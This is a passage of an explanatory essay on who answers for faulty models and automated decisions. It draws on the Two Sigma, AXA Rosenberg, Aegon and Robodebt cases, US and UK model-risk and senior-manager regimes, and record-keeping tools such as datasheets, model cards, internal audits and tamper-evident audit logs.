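*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu was motivated by his pay, which depended on the models. The firm paid him about $23 million for a single year. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that when the firm began to uncover his earlier changes, he made more to hide them. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024.

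In the January 2025 settlement, two Two Sigma companies agreed to pay $45 million each. The SEC penalised them for leaving a known weakness in place, lacking adequate written procedures and failing to supervise the modeller. It also objected to agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not complained to any government agency. No individual was a party to the settlement, so it imposed no sanction on the people who had known of the weakness since 2019. The firm emphasised, in a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients.

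The case against Wu is unresolved. On 11 September 2025 prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a civil suit the same day, asking the court to make him repay the money with interest, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business. Wu was already a fugitive, and *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, a report in the local newspaper West Side Spirit, described him as still missing later that month. American federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so the charges remain allegations until he appears.

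### A sum anyone could check

Unlike the investment models, Robodebt was too simple for an outsider to blame complexity for its failure. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used it to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly between the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

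But benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a woman claims a benefit for 16 fortnights while unemployed, then works for the remaining 10 fortnights of the year, earning A$1,300 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she appears under the averaging rule to have been overpaid by A$175 in each of the 16 fortnights, and she will receive a demand for A$2,800.

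Officials had reason to doubt the rule before it came into use. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how lawyers in the Department of Social Services questioned in late 2014 whether debts calculated this way were lawful. The proposal sent to ministers in 2015 did not mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had failed to make obvious enquiries and so allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, for staying silent about the proposal's misleading effect.

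Later warnings had little more effect. In 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled against several of these debts, but the government neither appealed nor changed the rule. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with similar debts were unlikely to hear of the rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid.

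The Australian government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore these costs.

The consequences for officials came later and were much smaller. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, reported that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two former department heads, Campbell and Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell in the department that ran the scheme. Campbell had failed to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to public criticism, among other breaches. Leon had misrepresented the scheme's legal position to the ombudsman. Some officials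 still in government received reprimands, fines or demotions, but the commission could not impose these penalties on people who had left.

The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. A watchdog criticised how the anti-corruption commission's head had handled a conflict of interest. After an independent reconsideration, the anti-corruption commission opened an investigation into all six in February 2025. It investigates corrupt conduct, so an official who sincerely believed in a bad averaging rule would fall outside its remit.

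### Who paid, and for what

| Case | Who introduced the fault | What the organisation paid | Individuals sanctioned or charged | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Two programmers | $216.8 million to clients and a $25 million penalty | Rosenberg: $2.5 million and an industry bar | Concealing the error and delaying its repair |
| Aegon/Transamerica | A junior analyst | $97.6 million, including $36.3 million in penalties | Beman: $65,000; Giles: $25,000 | Not making sure the models worked (Beman); weak compliance procedures (both) |
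| Two Sigma | Wu, allegedly | About $165 million to clients and $90 million in penalties | Wu: charged, but a fugitive in September 2025 | Alleged secret changes to models |
| Robodebt | Government officials | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation | Twelve officials found in breach; some reprimanded, fined or demoted | Failures over legal advice, misleading an ombudsman and other misconduct |

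The table suggests that organisations are held to account for a model's failure, and individuals for hiding the failure, tampering with the model or supervising it badly. Nobody in the table received a personal sanction just for writing a faulty formula. But only two of the cases can test whether people who make honest modelling errors escape punishment, because Wu's alleged changes were deliberate and the fault in Robodebt was a policy that conflicted with the law. Those two cases involved two programmers and one analyst, none of whom the SEC charged.

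Beman's case also blurs the distinction between supervision and modelling. The SEC sanctioned him for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the models worked. Someone who did not build a model can hardly come closer to being held responsible for an error in it. If the formulas had been correct, the firm's lack of checks might never have attracted attention.

The law explains part of the pattern. The provisions that the SEC applied to AXA Rosenberg and Aegon forbid firms to mislead investors and require them to have reasonable procedures. An investment firm may lawfully use a model that turns out to be wrong, but it breaks the law if it tells clients that the model controls risk when that part of the model is not working. Negligence is enough for several of these offences, so the SEC can penalise a firm without proving that anyone intended to deceive. A programmer who writes no marketing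 material and runs no compliance department is an unlikely target. A professional body that can discipline its members for incompetence might well have treated the programmers differently.

The publicly known cases probably exaggerate the role of concealment. If a firm corrects an error the same week and compensates its clients, a regulator may see no reason to act, and the public may never hear of it. Four well-documented scandals, three of them from one American regulator, are not enough to estimate how often modelling errors lead to personal sanctions in banks, hospitals or other employers. Researchers would need a list of failures that included those without an enforcement case.

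The settlements are also an incomplete record of who was at fault. Firms negotiate them, and the SEC may leave someone out for reasons unrelated to blame, as it did with the AXA Rosenberg executive who cooperated. Employers can also impose their own consequences, such as dismissal or a lost bonus. Aegon ended the analyst's employment the same summer it found the errors, although the SEC did not give the reason.

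Even so, there is a good argument for treating honest errors more leniently than concealment. The AXA Rosenberg employee who discovered the scaling error reported it to colleagues within days. Someone who expected a fine for a mistake in their own code would have had a reason to keep quiet. Two people will sometimes make a conversion error, and a firm that manages billions of dollars can afford a third person to check their work.

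But someone at AXA Rosenberg could have required that check in 2007, and the SEC did not identify them. It sanctioned Rosenberg for what he did after June 2009, when the error was already two years old. Only the company was held to account for the missing check. Rules that make banks assign a model to a named person before they use it, or make senior managers personally responsible for an area of the business, are meant to ensure that an individual is accountable too.

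## How do financial firms decide in advance who answers for a model?

Financial regulators in the United States and Britain want firms to decide who is responsible for a model before it fails. American regulators encourage banks to divide the work on each model among people who build it, people who answer for its use and people who look for faults in it. In Britain, a bank must name the senior manager responsible for each main area of its business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

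### A credit model and the people around it

The American approach took shape in the 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. A shorter text replaced it in April 2026, but the 2011 version describes the roles in more detail.

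If Marta's bank had followed it, the credit model would have an entry in an inventory of all the models the bank uses, is building or has recently retired. The entry would give the model's purpose, its inputs and any restrictions on its use, and name the people responsible for developing and validating it. One person or unit would keep the inventory for the whole bank, partly because several models may depend on the same data. If "months in current job" also fed a mortgage model, staff could use the inventory to find that model and check its data for the zeros.

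The model would also have an owner, usually someone in the business unit that uses it. Here that would be the head of consumer lending. The owner has "ultimate accountability" for the model's use and performance, which includes making sure that others build it properly and validate it, and giving the validators the information they need. An owner who expects to have to explain a refusal like Marta's has a reason to ask beforehand what the team did about missing data.

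The data scientist, as the developer, documents the model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it is weak. If the team adjusts the data based on an assumption, such as treating a blank as zero months in a job, it should record the assumption and analyse its effect. The developer should also test extreme input values, including zero, the lowest value that field can take. Either step could have exposed the analyst's rule before the bank refused anyone.

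Validators review the model next. They should have had no part in building or using it and have no stake in whether it passes. They examine the data and the design, vary the inputs to see how the output responds, and compare the model with alternatives. They can question the developer but should not rely only on the answers. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or tightly restrict its use, until someone fixes them.

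At Marta's bank, a risk committee gave the final approval. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank may assign such controls to individuals, committees or both, as long as the control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use. These staff may let a business unit use a model before validation is complete, but with safeguards such as a deadline. A deadline offers little protection unless someone enforces it, as Aegon showed when it missed its date for validating its models.

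After release, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened and reviews the model at least once a year. It sends significant changes back to the validators. Only approved staff can alter the code, and the system logs every change, which might have exposed the alterations at Two Sigma much sooner. The bank also studies overrides, when staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, it probably needs rebuilding. But the officer who handled Marta's application saw no reason to override the recommendation, so her case would not have appeared in that analysis either.

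Internal auditors review the process without repeating the validators' work. They check whether the inventory is complete, whether validation happened on time, and whether the validators were skilled, objective and senior enough to report bad news. An auditor who has helped to validate models should not assess the whole system. The auditors report to the board, which has ultimate responsibility.

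With these jobs in place, a regulator asking about Marta's refusal could question one person, the model's owner. The owner probably could not answer from memory, but could use the names and documents in the inventory to trace the refusal to the analyst's cleaning rule, if someone had written the rule down.

### Who can challenge a model effectively?

The arrangement depends on critical review by people who can get a model changed, which American regulators call effective challenge. In 2011 they listed incentives, competence and influence as the conditions for it. The conditions in the 2026 text are nearly the same: expertise, independence and organisational standing.

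A reviewer who meets only two of the conditions can fail badly. The data scientist who built Marta's model had the expertise to criticise it, and perhaps the standing, but wanted the bank to release it. The manager named on Aegon's funds was senior enough to object but didn't have the knowledge to do so. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the scaling error had the knowledge but lacked influence.

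Influence is the hardest of the three to provide by policy. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended giving validators explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher, and a manager with enough stature to get problems fixed. They also suggested that a bank look for a pattern of cases in which validation had led to changes in a model or its use. Such a pattern is better evidence of influence than an organisation chart, though it can mislead. If a team validates sixty models in a year and none changes as a result, the developers may be excellent or the validators may be timid. The bank could find out by planting known errors in copies of a few models and counting how many the team catches.

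The 2011 guidance also warns that the people who use a model every day may not challenge it if it barely affects their results, or if changing it would be expensive. It says they tend to look only at the parts that affect their own performance figures or pay, and rarely complain about an error in their favour. A lending department judged on its losses has little reason to object when a model rejects too many good customers. DeltaTribe's analysts showed a related weakness when they accepted the churn models because the important inputs were ones they already watched.

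### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, withdrew SR 11-7. Its successor, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
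| Who answers | A model owner with "ultimate accountability" | Clear roles with "well-defined accountability" |
| Validators' independence | Judged by results, with support from reporting lines and pay | Enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with limits or closer monitoring |
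| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in them does not count as a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The new text contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the narrower claim that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The footnote also cites existing regulations on the status of supervisory guidance. Such guidance was never law, so the legal position changed less than the new wording might suggest.

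Banks had nevertheless often treated the old guidance as a set of rules. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, reports feedback that people were applying the old one more prescriptively than intended, especially at small community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an earlier bulletin in which the agency had to explain that community banks need not validate their models every year. The 2011 guidance called for an annual review, which could simply confirm that earlier validation was still adequate.

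That history is the best argument for flexibility. A validator who spends a month on a harmless forecast of branch visits has less time for the credit model. SR 26-2 tells banks to concentrate on material models, those that affect large parts of the business or serve important purposes such as managing financial risk. Separate departments also don't guarantee independent judgement, and regulators acknowledged in 2011 that a bank should judge independence by actions and outcomes.

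But detailed guidance also helped validators argue their case. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model can more easily persuade the head of lending by pointing out that examiners will expect a completed validation. If the bank knows that examiners will not criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, the validator has to rely more on their own standing. Flexibility therefore does the least harm at banks where managers already listen to validators, but those banks have less need of guidance.

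The narrower definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, even though some of the worst failures involved them. Robodebt's averaging rule would not have counted as a model. Aegon's allocation models might still have qualified because they applied financial theory, but one of their errors was a missing percentage sign in a formula. A bank that removes its spreadsheets from the inventory will need another way to catch such mistakes.

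SR 26-2 also measures a model's importance by its effect on the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. If small loans to the self-employed are a tiny part of its business, a bank could reasonably class the model behind them as immaterial and monitor it only lightly, even though that model would determine whether Marta got a loan.

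The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are to choose suitable controls under their general risk management, and the agencies planned to ask them how they use AI. Leaving these systems out avoids detailed rules that could soon be out of date, but it also means that the most specific guidance doesn't cover the systems banks understand least. Harker (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure such systems operate safely. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners.

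### Responsibility matrices

Organisations outside banking often divide roles with a responsibility matrix. The best-known version is called RACI, after the four parts that people can play in a task. Someone is responsible for doing the work, someone is accountable for approving it, others are consulted beforehand, and others are informed afterwards. By convention, each task has only one accountable person. An invented matrix for Marta's bank might look like this:

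| Task | Analyst | Data scientist | Credit-risk manager | Head of consumer lending | Head of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define "default" | I | R | C | A | C |
| Clean the data | R | A | I | I | C |
| Set the cut-off | I | C | R | A | C |
| Validate the model | I | C | C | I | A, R |

The matrix fits on one page. The analyst would have known from it to get the cleaning approved, and the data scientist would have known that checking the inputs was their job, so the two could not each have assumed the other was checking them.

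The matrix's simplicity also causes its weaknesses. "Clean the data" may cover hundreds of small decisions, and a data scientist could approve the result without noticing the zeros. The format also allows a bank to make the head of consumer lending accountable for validation, which would put the model's owner in charge of criticism of the model. In RACI, "accountable" means having the final say on a task. The matrix includes no forum that can question the accountable person, so it covers only half of the relation that Bovens describes. It also has no row for the refusal, so although three people answer for the four tasks between them, nobody answers for what happened to Marta unless the bank also appoints a model owner.

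RACI covers only how a project is coordinated, so Urovi and colleagues designed their own matrix to include the project's wider social and ethical duties. Its sixteen cells combine four topics (transparency, accountability, privacy and societal values) with four things to examine (people, products, processes and impacts). One cell, for example, covers the unintended effects a project has on people's privacy after it ends. Six outside data scientists found the topics relevant, and the designers concluded from their comments that accountability had to include legal liability. When twenty colleagues tried to fit their own projects into the matrix, they needed extra questions to know what to write and advice on where to begin. The test showed how to make the matrix easier to fill in, but it did not compare projects with and without the matrix, so it cannot show whether anyone made better decisions.

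### Britain's named managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks on 7 March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, while the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they answer for. The firm also keeps a map showing how the managers' responsibilities fit together. One official role is for the most senior executive in charge of an area that no other role covers, so a bank cannot satisfy the regulator by naming a junior employee. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was in charge instead of reconstructing it from emails and conflicting memories.

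A manager has a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. If the firm still breaks the rules, the manager is not at fault as long as they did what someone in that position could reasonably have done.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty for breaking the regime's conduct rules for senior managers, seven years after the regime began. The case concerned a computer system, not a statistical model, but it shows what a regulator expects of an executive who depends on technical work by others.

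The Spanish bank Sabadell had taken over TSB in 2015 and planned to move it from the systems of TSB's former owner, Lloyds, to a new version of Sabadell's own. TSB had about 5.2 million customers. Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the move, and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell companies that would build and run the new system. He had been chief executive of the Spanish SABIS company before joining TSB. SABIS used 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

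By October 2017 TSB's board had heard that the bank still could not understand all the risks in this supply chain. A few services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already moved to the new system and were having problems. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could complete the rest.

On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three did so within a day. SABIS then wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about the few tests still to come. The PRA considered this letter and the suppliers' replies partly statements of "good intention or expectation". Nearly all of them mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter when the tests were complete, and did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically.

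TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the bank go ahead. It contained written assurances from the heads of the business areas, which were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph. In it, he wrote that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The letter from SABIS was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers.

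TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20–22 April. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve. The direct causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but the PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on an assurance he had not tested, and for failing to make sure TSB reassessed its supplier after the early problems. He settled the case, and the PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless.

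The PRA set Abarca's penalty at about £116,600, which was 15 per cent of his £777,357 income for the year, then cut it by 30 per cent to about £81,600 because he settled early. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined TSB a combined £48.65 million, almost 600 times what Abarca paid.

### When the manager cannot understand the model

Suppose a British lender used Marta's credit model, and its senior manager for lending had no training in statistics. The PRA holds that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", so the manager would remain responsible even if a data scientist or vendor had built the model. The TSB case suggests that, to take reasonable steps, a manager must ask the questions a competent outsider could ask and do some checking of the answers, but need not read the code.

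For a credit model, the manager might ask which tests remain unfinished, which kinds of applicant the tests left out, and who checked the vendor's claims. They could also ask how the model treats missing information, which would have revealed the zeros. If early results are poor, the manager should ask whether the people who built the model can fix it. The board should receive the evidence along with the answers, since a one-paragraph assurance gives its members nothing to question.

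If the data scientist honestly but wrongly reported that the inputs were clean, and the validators agreed, the manager may well have taken reasonable steps. Only the firm would then be answerable for Marta losing her loan because of the zeros. This is fair if the purpose is to punish managers only for what they could have prevented. But it means that even when a firm names a manager in advance, some harms may be no individual's fault.

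It is harder to decide who answers for a model that no one at the firm can explain. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* asks whether a manager needs only a general idea of how an AI tool works, or a deeper understanding of its more complex features. In January 2026, a report by members of Parliament, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, pressed the regulators to clarify such matters. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*, the committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough and recommended comprehensive, practical guidance from the FCA.

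The regulators thought their existing rules already covered AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank pointed to the model risk principles it issued to banks in 2023, which deliberately cover features of AI models. Those principles combine the American idea with the British one, because under them a bank should make a senior manager responsible for its whole system of model risk management.

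The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, reached a similar view. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes its finding that the framework "remains sound", but raises the question of what will happen when no human is left in the loop. The review left the senior managers regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. HSF Kramer concludes from the review that firms should, among other things, monitor results continuously instead of relying on validation before release, and be able to show how their senior managers take reasonable steps.

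The regime was changing for other reasons. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* promises firms more flexibility while keeping strong standards of accountability, which is similar to the American agencies' aim. The British reforms still leave a binding duty on a named person, whereas SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards.

In October 2026, the FCA then published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples were meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, supports the existing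 regime but had already asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", according to Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*.

On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the main message, that a firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use such systems. This makes clear who has to answer for the systems, but it is less helpful to a manager deciding how much testing is enough.

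Leaving the standard open has some merit, because an official checklist for AI could produce more paperwork like TSB's. The bank had a detailed grid of readiness questions, a virtual room full of evidence and more than forty reports from outside consultants, and its executives still signed almost identical statements. But a manager who cannot tell what the regulator will later consider reasonable may collect documents for their own defence, which is no better. Worked cases would help more than a checklist, especially cases in which the regulator decided that a manager had done enough, since penalty notices describe only managers who had not.

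### Do the schemes change what people do?

Both schemes have created work. According to Orrick, the American guidance of 2011 led to substantial spending on regular validation, documentation and new organisational structures. People whose job is to validate models will presumably find errors that nobody would otherwise have looked for. But spending is not evidence of fewer bad decisions. A fair test would compare errors at similar banks with and without strong validation, which outsiders would struggle to do because banks rarely publish the faults they catch.

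Evidence about the British regime is just as hard to interpret. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, so the threat to them was real. The regime covered Abarca for more than two years before TSB's move and did not prevent the failure, though it may have prevented others that nobody heard about. In September 2017 Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move because the bank was not ready, but the PRA does not say whether fear of a personal penalty played a part.

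A firm could also use these schemes to appoint a scapegoat in advance. It could name someone as the model's owner without giving them the staff to examine the model or the power to stop it, then give the regulator that person's name when something goes wrong. Aegon came close to this when it refused to take the manager's name off its funds. Thompson's argument for holding overseers to account would not justify blaming such a person, because someone who cannot get a defect fixed has not neglected the job.

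Abarca is a poor example of a scapegoat, because he sat on the bank's executive committee, chaired the committee that ran the migration and had already helped to delay it once. The PRA also criticised his own conduct. Macfarlanes noted that it remained open whether a senior manager would be liable for failings by the people below them. Still, the new system was a central aim of Sabadell's takeover, and Sabadell also owned the supplier he was supposed to challenge. Someone in that position may have the formal authority to say no but face serious consequences for using it.

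Before accepting responsibility for a model, a manager can find out how much authority comes with it by asking to see the validation report, requesting an extra test and proposing a later release date. If the firm refuses all three, it is making them accountable without giving them the authority they need. Under the British regime, a regulator can consider what authority the manager actually had, because the steps they could reasonably have taken depend on what was possible in their position. The regulator can also penalise the firm separately. An ordinary responsibility matrix has no such check, so a company can list someone as "accountable" who has never been allowed to stop a project.

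## Which records and audits let an outsider reconstruct a decision?

A named manager can explain Marta's refusal only if the people who built and used the model kept the necessary records. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, choices and people that produced it. A bank's model inventory provides some traceability, but it describes models rather than individual decisions like Marta's.

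### A log entry for one refusal

The table is an invented record of Marta's refusal. The last column gives the question that each line lets an outsider settle.

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No. 48213, 12 March, 10:42; loan of €8,000 refused | Which decision is this? |
| Inputs received | Self-employed; months in current job: blank | What did the bank know about the applicant? |
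| Inputs scored | Months in current job: 0 | What did the model use? |
| Data version | Past loans, extract 3 | Which cases did the team train the model on? |
| Exclusions and repairs | No rejected applicants; blank job field set to 0 by analyst; approved by: (empty) | Who was missing, what did staff alter, and who agreed? |
| Target | 90 days behind on payments within two years | What did the model predict? |
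| Metrics | Precision 40%, recall 60%, specificity 90%, on 1,000 loans | How often is it wrong, and in which direction? |
| Model version | 2.1 | Which model produced the score? |
| Score and cut-off | 23%; refuse at 20% or more; set by credit-risk manager | How close was the case, and who drew the line? |
| Approver | Risk committee, 18 November | Who allowed the bank to use the model? |
| Override | Available to loan officer; not used | Could a person have changed the result? |

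Most of these lines are the same for every applicant, so the bank could store them once, under the model's version number, and put that number in each decision's entry instead.

An outsider who compares the two lines on inputs can see that a blank became a zero. To check whether this affected the decision, they would rerun version 2.1 with Marta's eleven years entered as 132 months, which would bring the score below the cut-off. They can do this only if the bank has kept the model itself and the cleaning code, not just the version number.

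The entry doesn't show why the analyst chose zero or whether 20 per cent was a sensible cut-off. Someone would have to write down the reasons for those choices. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that the options a team dismissed are often worth recording too.

### Documents about data and models

Gebru and colleagues' widely cited proposal, datasheets for datasets, would standardise what developers write down about their data. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to electronics, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet covers why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

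The zero rule belongs in the datasheet's section on cleaning. But Cobbe and colleagues observe that the people who collect data may be unable to complete that section, because the model's developers often clean the data later. At Marta's bank, a datasheet written before the analyst cleaned the loan records would have been accurate but would not have mentioned the zeros.

Model cards, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, describe a trained model under nine headings, including intended use, training and test data, performance and known limitations. They can report performance separately for different groups of people. If the bank had tested the model on self-employed borrowers, the card might have shown that the model rejected far too many creditworthy ones. But the developers choose the groups, and a team worried about sex or age may not think of employment status.

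Neither document describes what happened on the day the bank refused Marta. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents snapshots because they usually summarise a model as it was at release. If the credit-risk manager later moved the cut-off, an old model card would give the wrong error rates.

Cobbe and colleagues start from the decision process instead of the model. They take their approach from English administrative law, the law on decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official followed a proper process, and seldom whether the outcome was right. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on facts that are wrong. A reviewer can apply these tests without understanding a model's weights.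 The zero fails the last test, because Marta had not just started her job. Cobbe and colleagues argue only that reviewers should examine the whole process in the same way, not that private companies should meet the standards for public bodies.

Their framework has four stages and twelve steps. The last column applies it to Marta's bank.

| Stage | Steps | What the bank might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why it wanted a model, who might lose out, contracts with vendors |
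| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Sources of the loan records, the zero rule, models tried and dropped |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Instructions to loan officers, Marta's inputs and score, how the bank told her |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what changed, who received which records |

For the decision itself, they want organisations to record what staff actually do, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. They advise against recording everything, and say the records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will ask for an account.

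This leaves a lot to the organisation's judgement. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when people don't think to record something because they don't realise it matters. An analyst who considered the zero too trivial to mention probably wouldn't have logged it either. Software that automatically saves each input before and after cleaning would have recorded it anyway.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

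An auditor can also look for information that nobody thought to record. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to conduct before releasing a product. Internal auditors can usually inspect training data and unfinished models, which companies often withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. The paper illustrates the audit with a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

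In the scoping stage, the auditors establish the product's purpose, which principles the company has promised to follow, and whom the product might harm. In the mapping stage, they list who worked on which part and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and deciding which are most serious. For example, the booth might fail people who show happiness differently, including some autistic people.

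The third stage is to collect documents, including datasheets and model cards. The auditors can write any missing documents themselves or have the product team write them. The booth's datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the model fail and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. For the booth, these might include training on more varied faces and asking customers for permission first. For a second invented product, a tool that screens families for child abuse, the company might abandon the project.

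All the documents go into a design history file, an idea Raji and colleagues borrowed from the makers of medical devices. The file should let someone reconstruct the main decisions made during development. At Marta's bank, the mapping interviews would have been the best chance to find the zeros, because an auditor could have asked the analyst how they handled missing data. Documents written during the audit are weaker evidence because they depend on what people remember or are willing to admit.

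The auditors work for the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues accept that this makes independence difficult. They also judge the product mainly by the company's own principles, so a bank that never promised to treat the self-employed fairly could pass even if its product treated them unfairly. The audit takes place before release, so its file contains nothing about any particular applicant.

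### A log that reveals tampering

Ojewale and colleagues designed a continuous record for large language models. Software adds an entry when someone trains, tests, releases or reconfigures a model. People add entries for approvals, waivers of the usual controls, and formal declarations, such as a statement that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry contains the time, the person or system that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved.

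In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. In many companies, an investigator would have to search configuration files, test records and emails to find out which version of the chatbot the customer used. With the audit trail, they could filter entries by deployment and date to find the version, its settings and the person who approved it. An industry could also require an approval entry before any release. Aegon launched a fund before anyone had validated its model, and under such a rule that would have left a visible gap in the audit trail.

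The log links its entries so that a reader can detect changes. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small edit produces a different code. The log calculates each entry's code from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes "0" to "132" in entry 500, the entry no longer matches its recorded code or its link to entry 501.

A person who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later code, or delete the most recent entries. To guard against this, a company can have each writer sign their entries cryptographically, or send codes to an outside timestamping service. Even then, the codes show only that nobody has altered an entry, not that it was true when written.

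Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that developers could add such a log with few changes to their code. They have not yet studied how auditors use it, or whether people behave differently when they know it exists. They also acknowledge that a log records the order of events but does not show which one caused the harm.

### Rerunning the system to find who made the difference

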